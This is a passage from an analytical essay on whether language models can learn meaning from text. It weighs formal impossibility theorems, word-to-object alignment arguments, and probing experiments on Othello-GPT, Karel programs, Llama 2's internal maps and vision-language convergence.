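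The learner can tell that `7+4` and `9+2` are equal even though it represents eleven by 24, so emulation requires little. It has learned nothing about the number eleven itself. As in the permutation argument, its answers would have been the same if the symbols had referred to other things related in the same way. Merrill and colleagues accept that if an expression's meaning is the object it refers to, a system without grounding can't understand that meaning. Their theorems concern only whether such a system can reproduce relations among meanings, such as whether two expressions have the same value.

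Variables break transparency, because `x` can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. The second theorem uses a family of languages based on Python. Some programs in these languages look like this:

```
def leq():
    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

Others are the same except that the last line is `print(True)`. In place of 1000 there can be any whole number. M has one fixed value throughout a language, but no program states it, and it may be infinite. The expression `leq()` is true if the number in the program is less than M. A learner that doesn't know M has to represent `leq()` and `True` well enough for someone to tell, in any program, whether they have the same value. Merrill and colleagues prove that this is impossible:

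1. Suppose M is infinite. Then `leq()` is always true, and the learner gets a yes every time it asks whether `leq()` equals `True`.
2. It must stop asking at some point. Say the largest number in any program it asked about was 1,000.
3. If M had been 1,001, all the answers would have been the same, so the learner would have ended up with the same representations.
4. In a program with the number 2,000, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The same representations can't give the right result in both languages.

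The same argument works wherever the learner stops, so no computer can emulate every language in the family.

Changing values are not enough to cause the problem. If M had to be finite, the learner could find it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it got a no. Merrill and colleagues also point out that a learner who only needs to deal with numbers up to some limit can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. Where the theorem does apply, a human programmer who didn't know M couldn't find it by asking such questions either, so the theorem doesn't identify anything that people have and machines lack.

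Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect the added complexity of a language like English to make emulation harder. One reason to agree is that an expression's value in their model depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "the dog" refers to in English may depend on which dog is in the street. However, their definition of emulation allows no mistakes. People misunderstand one another and we still say they know English, so a fair test would have to tolerate some errors, which could make it easier to pass.

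In one respect the model gives the learner an unrealistic advantage, because a real learner can't ask questions or count on true answers. Merrill and colleagues consider text by several authors who disagree. Suppose the learner finds out only that at least one author would assert that two sentences have the same truth value. Ann and Bob might both think both sentences false, or Ann might think so while Bob thinks the second one is true. Ann would make the assertion either way, so the learner can't tell these cases apart, even though somebody accepts the second sentence in only one of them. Real text also includes other things Bob wrote, so a learner might be able to distinguish the two authors.

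### What an utterance leaves open

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (August 2026), Cheng and Cotterell take a different approach, using information theory to ask how often any system could recover what a speaker intends from the words alone. In their model, the speaker intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. The context includes everything except the current utterance, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they said earlier. A listener who shares the context infers M from U and C.

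They borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" and means that someone should bring him one. Suppose a foreman has four equally common messages: bring the slab, lift it, drop it and leave it. Half the time he gives the full instruction. The other half he shouts only "Slab!", and the workers can tell from the state of the job what he wants. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and two bits that of a choice among four equally likely options. Someone who hears only the words has no uncertainty half the time and two bits the other half, or one bit on average. The equation behind Cheng and Cotterell's results divides this uncertainty into two parts:

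`H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)`

The term on the left is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains if one also knows the context, and the second is how much uncertainty the context removes. For the foreman this is 1 = 0 + 1, because the workers always understand him.

The first theorem turns this uncertainty into a limit on success. If there are k possible meanings, and a system gets the meaning wrong with probability e, then:

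`e × log2(k − 1) + h(e) ≥ H(M | U)`

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the system is wrong on a given occasion. With four meanings and one bit of uncertainty, e must be at least about 0.19, so no system can be right more than about 81% of the time. The best achievable accuracy can be lower than this limit. In the foreman's case, the best strategy is to get every full instruction right and guess at "Slab!", which gives 62.5%.

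The theorem applies to every way of processing the words, including a perfect network trained on infinite text. The proof is a short application of Fano's inequality, a standard result. It mainly assumes that speaker and listener share the same context and that the listener hears one utterance and does not reply. Cheng and Cotterell also assume that people who know the context usually understand each other, so they attribute most of the remaining uncertainty to missing context.

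A second theorem covers meanings that vary continuously, like colours, and counts a guess as correct if it is close enough to what the speaker meant. The proof selects reference points at least twice the permitted error apart, and assumes that any correct guess reveals which reference point is nearest to the meaning. This isn't true of meanings that lie between two points. Suppose the points are 0, 1 and 2, the permitted error is a half, and speakers mean 0.49 or 0.51 equally often, whatever words they use. A system that always guesses 0.5 is always correct, but it can't tell whether the nearest point is 0 or 1, and the formula would limit its success to about 77%. The theorem needs an extra condition, for example that speakers only mean the reference points themselves.

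Cheng and Cotterell tested the first theorem on Mandarin, which lets speakers leave out pronouns. They took a sample from about 900,000 television subtitles, about a fifth of which omit the pronoun, and asked which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. They calculated a ceiling of about 94% on accuracy. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%. Decoders trained on the internal states of six language models did little better, so the rest of the sentence helped little. This result is more informative than the ceiling, which is not strictly a limit on those models because Cheng and Cotterell count only thirteen kinds of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. The models read whole sentences, which could contain other clues.

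I think the title overstates what the theorems show. They limit what anyone can recover from a single utterance without its context, including a person who receives the note "Slab!" in the post. Cheng and Cotterell trained their decoders on utterances paired with the correct meanings, which the octopus never had, so the theorems don't address whether a learner could discover those pairings from strings. If every utterance in a language had exactly one possible meaning, the ceiling would be 100%, but the octopus would still lack those pairings.

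They also say that Merrill and colleagues, using very different methods, likewise find that grounding outside language is what is missing. But their notion of context includes the earlier conversation, which is more text. In a Mandarin dialogue, for example, the previous line "Did your sister come?" may show who an omitted pronoun refers to.

### Matching words with things

According to Xie and Alanwar, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard argues that a learner probably can work out what words refer to from raw text. He reasons that people everywhere talk about much the same world, so the pattern of relations among words should be similar across languages and should also resemble the relations among the things themselves. He limits the claim to the standing meanings of words, and doesn't argue that text reveals what a speaker intends on a particular occasion.

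Translation gives the idea some support. Researchers have trained one network on text in one language and another on text in a second language, with no dictionary or translated sentences, and then aligned the two spaces of word vectors by their shape. In 2020, Bender and Koller granted that if this method became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but said they would infer instead that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

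The step from words to things works the same way. Suppose the octopus surfaces and sees three unfamiliar objects, X, Y and Z. It can judge how similar they look, and it remembers how similar the three words were.

| Words | Similarity | Objects | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coconut" and "mango" | 0.97 | X and Y | 0.85 |
| "coconut" and "nail" | 0.25 | X and Z | 0.30 |
| "mango" and "nail" | 0.08 | Y and Z | 0.10 |

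There are six ways to pair the words with the objects, and only one puts the similarities among the words in the same order as the similarities among the objects. In that pairing, X is a coconut, Y is a mango and Z is a nail, and the octopus has learned this without anyone pointing at the objects.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched the internal spaces of separately trained vision and language models without any paired examples. With ten categories, few enough for a computer to check all 3,628,800 possible matchings, they got up to 100% right. The method labelled photographs from a standard ten-category collection correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This task is close to the photograph case that Bender and Koller thought hopeless. *Alignment among Language,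 Vision and Action Representations* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that learned by acting in an environment, and finds that their representations also converge with those learned from text.

These results weaken Bender and Koller's argument, but they depend on the octopus seeing the objects. It has to match the pattern of similarities among the objects to the pattern in the text. The experiments therefore show that text contains enough information to work out what some words refer to once a learner can perceive the things. They don't show that a learner with only text could do it. Newman's objection still applies to that learner, because a pattern of similarities by itself fits countless collections of things. It applies less to the octopus at the surface, which compares the words with particular objects by a particular relation, how similar the objects look. Even then, the pattern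 may be too regular to show which word goes with which object. If X and Y had been equally similar to Z, and "coconut" and "mango" equally similar to "nail", the octopus could not have told which was which.

Søgaard also points out that the octopus shares more with A and B than Bender and Koller intended. If it can tell when messages arrive, it might connect one greeting with mornings, or the word "storm" with certain times of year. A few such links could help determine the meanings of other words.

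Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained systems arrive at a shared structure, but doubt that it must reflect the world as such. It might come from the methods used to build the networks, how human brains process information, or conditions on Earth that shape all our data. This doubt matters more for Søgaard's explanation than for the octopus, because if human interests shaped both the text and the choice of photographs, the two patterns would still match and the octopus could still find the coconut.

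### Systems that get more than text

All these arguments concern learners that have only strings, but the most capable current systems have more than strings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lets the term "language model" cover models that process images, computer code and commands to tools. It defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adjust their actions.

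Bender and Koller limit their argument to models trained on form alone. They wrote that if training adds other data, a model could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. Even a few links between words and other data may do much to ground a vocabulary learned mainly from text. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to pair two new words with two new images, using only their similarities to words and images it had already linked. It chose the right pairing about 80% of the time with about 21 links and about 90% with 83 links, where guessing would give 50%.

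Merrill and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't carry over to a system that can run code. Their learner had to finish asking questions before anyone told it which program to consider. An agent given a program containing the number 2,000 can run it and see what it prints. It may never find out whether M is infinite, but it doesn't need to know that to be right about any program it can run.

Cheng and Cotterell's limit is different because it depends on a system's current input, not on its training. Three of the six models in their Mandarin test had also learned from images, and two of those had learned from human instructions too, but none of this helped much when the input was only a subtitle. If a user types "Can you fix it?" and attaches nothing, the input doesn't specify what "it" is, and more training can't supply that information. If the system also receives the earlier conversation,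 a photograph or a view of the user's screen, the input includes part of the context and the limit rises. Cheng and Cotterell leave the limits for such inputs to future work.

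## What trained networks have been found to represent

Formal results can limit what any learner could extract from text, but finding out what a particular network has extracted requires experiments. Researchers can record and change any number a network computes. Since 2022 they have used this access to test whether networks trained only on sequences of symbols come to track what the symbols describe, such as the pieces on a game board or the locations of cities. Most of the networks were small or are now several years old, so the experiments show what training on symbols can produce but provide little evidence about the limits of current models.

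### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a token, it computes a series of internal states, each a row of numbers. Researchers can test whether these states carry a particular piece of information by training a small classifier, called a probe. They run the network on many inputs, save the states, label each one with the right answer, and train the probe to predict the label from the state. If the probe also gives the right answers for states it wasn't trained on, the states carry that information.

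A probe can succeed, however, even if the network hasn't worked out the answer, because the network's states may contain a record of the input from which the probe works out the answer itself. A large enough classifier might get the answers from the raw text alone. Researchers therefore keep probes small. A linear probe can only multiply each number in a state by a weight and add up the results, while a nonlinear probe is a small network that can compute more itself. Researchers also compare a probe's score with a control, such as the score of a probe trained on a network whose weights are still random.

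Even if the network did work out the information, it may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers keep the input the same, alter the internal state until the probe gives a different answer, and check whether the output changes to match. A probe tests the first of the three conditions on representation, that a state carries information, and this intervention tests the second, that the system uses it. Neither tests the third, that the state has a standard of correctness, which depends on what training preserved the state for.

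### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024) tests whether a network that had learned to write programs also represented their meanings. The programs were in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker.

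Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, written out as tokens, followed by a program of six to ten instructions. The first grid in each pair showed the situation before the program ran, and the second showed it afterwards. No text showed the grid partway through a program. Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next token.

Jin and Rinard then gave the network new sets of five pairs and let it write the programs. A program counted as correct if it turned the first grid of every pair into the second. Progress came in three phases:

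| Share of training completed | Correct programs | What the network wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | About 10% | Highly repetitive programs, at one point nine `pickMarker` instructions whatever the grids |
| 50% to 75% | From 10% to 25% | Much more varied programs |
| 75% to 100% | From 25% to 92.4% | Equally varied programs, which increasingly did what the grids required |

Jin and Rinard call the second phase syntax acquisition and the third semantics acquisition. In the second phase, the network mainly learned the statistics of program texts. "Syntax" can't mean grammar here, because Jin and Rinard let the network choose only program tokens, so its output was always well formed.

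They also probed the network's states as it wrote, predicting after each instruction which way the robot was facing, its distance and direction from its starting point, and whether it was facing an obstacle. At the end of training, the combined score for the three predictions was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for the strongest nonlinear one. During the second half of training, the scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

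The probes could also predict the robot's situation after instructions the network had not yet written. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the network encodes what it is going to write, but the evidence is thin. Two instructions ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that nothing would change. One instruction ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, lower than the 83.9% for that assumption.

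The main worry is that the network's states contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and that the probe itself learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. They kept the same programs and network states, worked out where the robot would have gone under two other sets of meanings, and trained new probes to predict that.

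| Instruction | Original meaning | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move forward | move forward | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north with no obstacles near it, and the program is `turnRight`, `move`, `move`. Under the original meanings, it ends up two spaces east, facing east, and under the flip meanings, two spaces west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it moves one space north and then turns left twice, so it ends up facing south.

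If the states held only a record of the text, new probes should learn the new meanings as well as the original probes learned the original ones. They did worse. The strongest type of probe scored 80.6% on the flip meanings and 76.1% on the adversarial ones, compared with 82.3% on the original meanings. Linear probes scored 57.3% and 53.1%, compared with 63.2%. The gap between the original and flip meanings also grew as the network's programs improved, as we would expect if the network was learning to track the robot.

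This control is clever but not conclusive. The adversarial meanings are inherently harder to follow, since four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two originally. The flip meanings are a fairer comparison because they produce a mirror image, but the gap there is only about two to six points. The network's input also included the grids that show where the robot should finish under the original meanings. A record that included those grids could help a probe with the original meanings but not with the others.

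The result, if we accept it, concerns semantics in the programmer's sense of what a program does. Bender and Koller had allowed that a learner might get some meaning from programs paired with tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise the tests. Nobody had equipped this network to do so. But the grids were also strings of tokens, and there was no robot, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can connect symbols with anything but other symbols.

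The probe results suggest that the network meets the first condition on representation, which is that its states carry information about what they represent. The experiment doesn't directly test the second condition, that the network uses this information, because Jin and Rinard changed the meanings they gave the probes without changing the network's states. On a functional theory, the network plausibly meets the third condition. Every program in the training text was correct, so a state that tracked the robot would have helped the network predict the next instruction, and a state that tracked it wrongly would have led to errors.

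### A board game learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, directly tested whether a network uses what it represents. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves such as "E3". In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

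After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to determine whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of tiles. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% when trained on a network with random weights. The low error rate therefore depended on the network's training, not just on the probes' ability to compute the board themselves.

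In the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal states until the probe classified a white disc as black, while leaving the list of moves in the input unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. For example, if a row reads black, white, empty, Black can play on the empty tile because that traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another line.

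They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in a game and 1,000 that can't. If the network had ignored the change, its predictions would have wrongly included or left out an average of 2.68 moves in the first group and 2.59 in the second. After the intervention, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. The network evidently used its internal board to choose moves. The result for impossible positions is especially strong evidence of this, because no game in the training data could have led to them.

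Linear probes had done poorly at telling black discs from white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, reported that they do well on the same trained network when they look for "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead. A black disc is mine when Black is to play and my opponent's when White is, so no single weighted sum can give the right colour in both cases. A failed probe may therefore show only that researchers looked for the wrong categories.

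In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the features the models learned were very similar.

It is easy to overestimate what a network has learned. Li and colleagues had also trained a copy on about 112,000 championship games. Its predicted moves were illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probes of its states misclassified about 9.4% of tiles, which is still far better than a network with random weights. But Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that this copy had not recovered the rules of the game. When they replaced one of its predicted moves with another legal move, it failed immediately, while the copy trained on random games continued almost perfectly.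 The championship copy may have failed because champions rarely make the odd moves that would reveal the rules, or because it was trained on far fewer games.

Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on routes through city streets. Two routes that end in the same situation allow the same continuations, so a network that tracks its location should treat them alike. A network trained on random routes scored 100% on this test when it covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer continuations. Predicting the next turn correctly is therefore poor evidence that a network has an accurate map.

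The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games meets the conditions of information and use about as clearly as any network studied. It arguably meets the third condition too, because training preserved the internal board for its help in predicting moves, and a disc of the wrong colour on that board leads to wrong predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière had suggested that next-token training might be enough to give internal states a function in narrow domains like this one.

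It is less clear what the states are about. A computer generated the random games, so there were never any discs or boards. The states track positions in an abstract game, and the same lists of moves would fit a game with 64 lamps that can be off, red or green. The result therefore supports semantics in the sense of conceptual role, since the states stand in the right relations to one another and to the moves, but it doesn't show that a state refers to a disc.

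### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models have a model of the world by trying to extract a map from them. They ran nearly 40,000 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal state at the last token of the name. They also trained probes to predict dates for historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines.

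They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, gave these results:

| What the probe predicted | R² |
|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 |
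| Publication date of news headlines | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the information is easy to read off. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a more recent method that fits a curve or surface to the states instead of a few straight directions. On the smallest Llama 2 model, it also recovered release dates and American locations.

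Gurnee and Tegmark point out that their probes could mislead if the model stored only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn to put every French town in the middle of France, and would score well on a world map even though the model did not represent where the towns are. To check for this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country.

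Gurnee and Tegmark scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average was 0.071 when the probe's training data included the country and 0.164 when they didn't. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the other countries but in the wrong spot. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned something like a map and that the probe supplies the conversion into latitude and longitude.

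This is a practical version of the problem that Newman raised for theories on which only structure matters. The model's states seem to place countries correctly relative to one another, but the probe needed examples with known coordinates to connect this arrangement to the globe. Text can also encode the geography of a fictional place, as Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found for Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*, in work that Gurnee and Tegmark cite. So recovering a map with a probe doesn't show that the states refer to places. If the states are about Rome and not Middle-earth, that is because of where the text came from.

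The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than for Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units whose activity varied with a place's location or a work's date. They gave the smallest model the start of a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, ending with the digits "19", and fixed one of these units at various levels. In all three cases this changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a unit that responded to location made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". These tests covered a few units and sentences and did not alter a whole map, whereas Li and colleagues altered a whole board.

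The experiment partly supports a claim about semantics in the sense of reference and truth. The states carry information about real cities, and the model seems to use some of it. It is harder to establish a standard by which the states could be correct or incorrect. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human rankings for such a standard, but Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama 2, which had not been trained that way. If these states have the function of tracking where cities are, they must have acquired it from text prediction alone.

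### Whether text and pictures lead to the same structure

These probes find what researchers already have labels for. Another approach directly compares two networks, one trained on text and one on pictures. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

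Their theoretical argument describes an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Some training methods make two items similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict:

`similarity(a, b) = log( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )`

If rain and umbrellas each occur in a tenth of all scenes and occur together in a twentieth, they occur together five times as often as chance would predict, so their similarity is log 5. Pictures of the two occur together as often as sentences about them, so a network trained on either would arrive at the same similarities. The argument depends on a one-to-one correspondence between pictures and sentences, which real data lack. Huh and colleagues admit that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

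To test whether vision and language models represent things in similar ways, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For a picture of a beagle, they would find the ten pictures whose states in a vision model were closest to the beagle's, and the ten captions whose states in a language model were closest to its caption's. If two of those captions belonged to pictures among the ten, the beagle's score would be 0.2. Language models that were better at predicting text generally had higher average scores, but the highest average was only 0.16. Perfect agreement would give 1, and chance about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

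Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that better models can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. They identified two causes:

- **Width.** Better models tend to have longer rows of numbers. Some measures of similarity then give higher scores even for unrelated data.
- **Depth.** Researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers mean more chances of a good match by luck, just as the highest of ten dice is usually higher than the highest of two.

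Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, repeat the whole comparison many times, and find a threshold that these meaningless scores rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is:

`corrected = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)`

with anything below zero counted as zero. If two networks score 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

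The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and one measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the items, from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the original hypothesis with a weaker one, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

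Later studies in 2026 disagree about how much is left:

- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared the 1,024 items with up to 15 million others. The score for ten shared neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matched its caption with captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but not fine detail.
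- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each network by the shortest set of connections that joins them all, and compared which items the two sets connected. Agreement on this measure survived the correction too. They infer that the shared structure extends beyond small neighbourhoods, although the distances still fail to match.
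- Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that better language models still match vision models more closely if the captions are clean and informative. The best scores were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.
- Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can fully align existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become.

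The last finding is compatible with a demonstration in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). Researchers used a single linear map, fitted to 30,000 captioned pictures, to connect trained image networks to a language model they had tuned only on text. The system could describe new pictures, with captions such as "A woman cutting a cake at a table". But a map can convey the gist of a picture without aligning the two representations exactly.

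Kim argues that the world is the simplest explanation of convergence, since it is the one thing that independent training data have in common. That is a reasonable inference, but the comparisons measure how closely two networks match each other, not how closely either matches the world. They also don't show that the networks use the shared structure or that anything makes it correct. They are evidence, at most, that the networks meet the first condition on representation and have semantics in the sense of conceptual role.

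The recalibrated evidence also qualifies the story of the octopus that surfaces and matches words to things by comparing patterns of similarity. If those patterns reliably agree only for broad categories, the octopus could tell the fruit from the nail but might confuse the coconut with the mango.

### Learning the form before the meaning

If a network can learn both form and meaning from text, we can ask which it learns first. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) studies four rare English expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that tiny rocks are easier to lift than huge ones. "Let alone" also has grammatical restrictions, such as normally needing a negative, so "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one"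 sounds wrong.

A model might prefer the sentence "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" simply because it is true of rocks, so Scivetti and colleagues compared each case with one that had "or" in place of "let alone". As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives the "easier" continuation four times the probability of the "harder" one after the sentence with "or", and ten times the probability after the sentence with "let alone". The model gets this item right because "let alone" strengthened its preference. If the ratio had stayed at four or fallen, the model would have got the item wrong, even though it still preferred the true sentence.

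One study tested 36 models on grammar and meaning. Even very small models did well on grammar. On meaning, nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million weights did no better than chance, while a few at around that size scored over 90%. The models trained on roughly as much language as a person takes in while growing up all failed the tests of meaning.

Scivetti and colleagues also tested a larger model, Pythia-12b, at different points in its training. Its scores on grammar peaked long before its scores on meaning rose. Gains on meaning correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a separate test of knowledge about physical relations. They also tested the model on "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which falsely implies that a tiny rock is harder to lift than a huge one. By the end of training, "let alone" shifted the model's predictions in the implied direction here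 as well, so the model was not just relying on what it had learned about rocks.

Jin and Rinard found a similar order, although "form" and "meaning" stood for different things in the two studies. Both studies show that a network can have much of the form without the meaning, which agrees with the weak reading of Searle's premise, that syntax is not always sufficient for semantics. But the meaning came later, from more training of the same kind on the same kind of text. This doesn't refute the strong reading, because Searle would deny that what came later was meaning in his sense.

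Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of grammar and meaning differ in kind, which makes it harder to compare when a model learns each. They also tested only English, and the link with physical knowledge is a correlation. The study concerns understanding as skill in drawing the right conclusions, which is close to conceptual role. They measured only sentence probabilities, so the study provides no evidence about whether any internal state meets the three conditions.

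### Tracking a structure and grasping it

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the networks understand anything. Kim grants that a system can reliably track a structure without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. Searle could add that he might do Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, including the changes Li and colleagues made to its states, without ever learning that there was a game. The words "black" and "white" come from the researchers who labelled the probe's training examples, as the words "deadly" and "fast" came from the person who drew the graph of animals.

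How much this answer proves depends on what grasping adds to tracking. If it adds conscious understanding, probes and interventions can't show whether a network grasps anything, but they can't show whether an animal does either. Neuroscientists have found brain cells that respond to an animal's location, and Gurnee and Tegmark compare their own results with that research. We can say that a rat's brain represents its location without first deciding what the rat understands, and by the same standard we can say that a network represents a board.

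Grasping a structure might instead mean being able to use it flexibly, including in unfamiliar situations. The detours were one experimental test of this. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed and the copy trained on championship games failed, although probes could read most of the board from both. A thermostat would fail any such test, since it can only use the temperature to switch the heating on or off. So the thermostat comparison fits some networks better than others.

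The sceptic's answer is strongest if grasping a structure means knowing what it is a structure of. The lists of moves used to train Othello-GPT contained nothing to show whether the game involved discs or lamps. There is a better case that Llama 2's internal map is about real places, because people who had been to Rome, or had learned the name from others who had, wrote the text it came from. If that history makes the model's states about Rome, the evidence lies in how the training text came about, which probes and interventions on the network can't detect.
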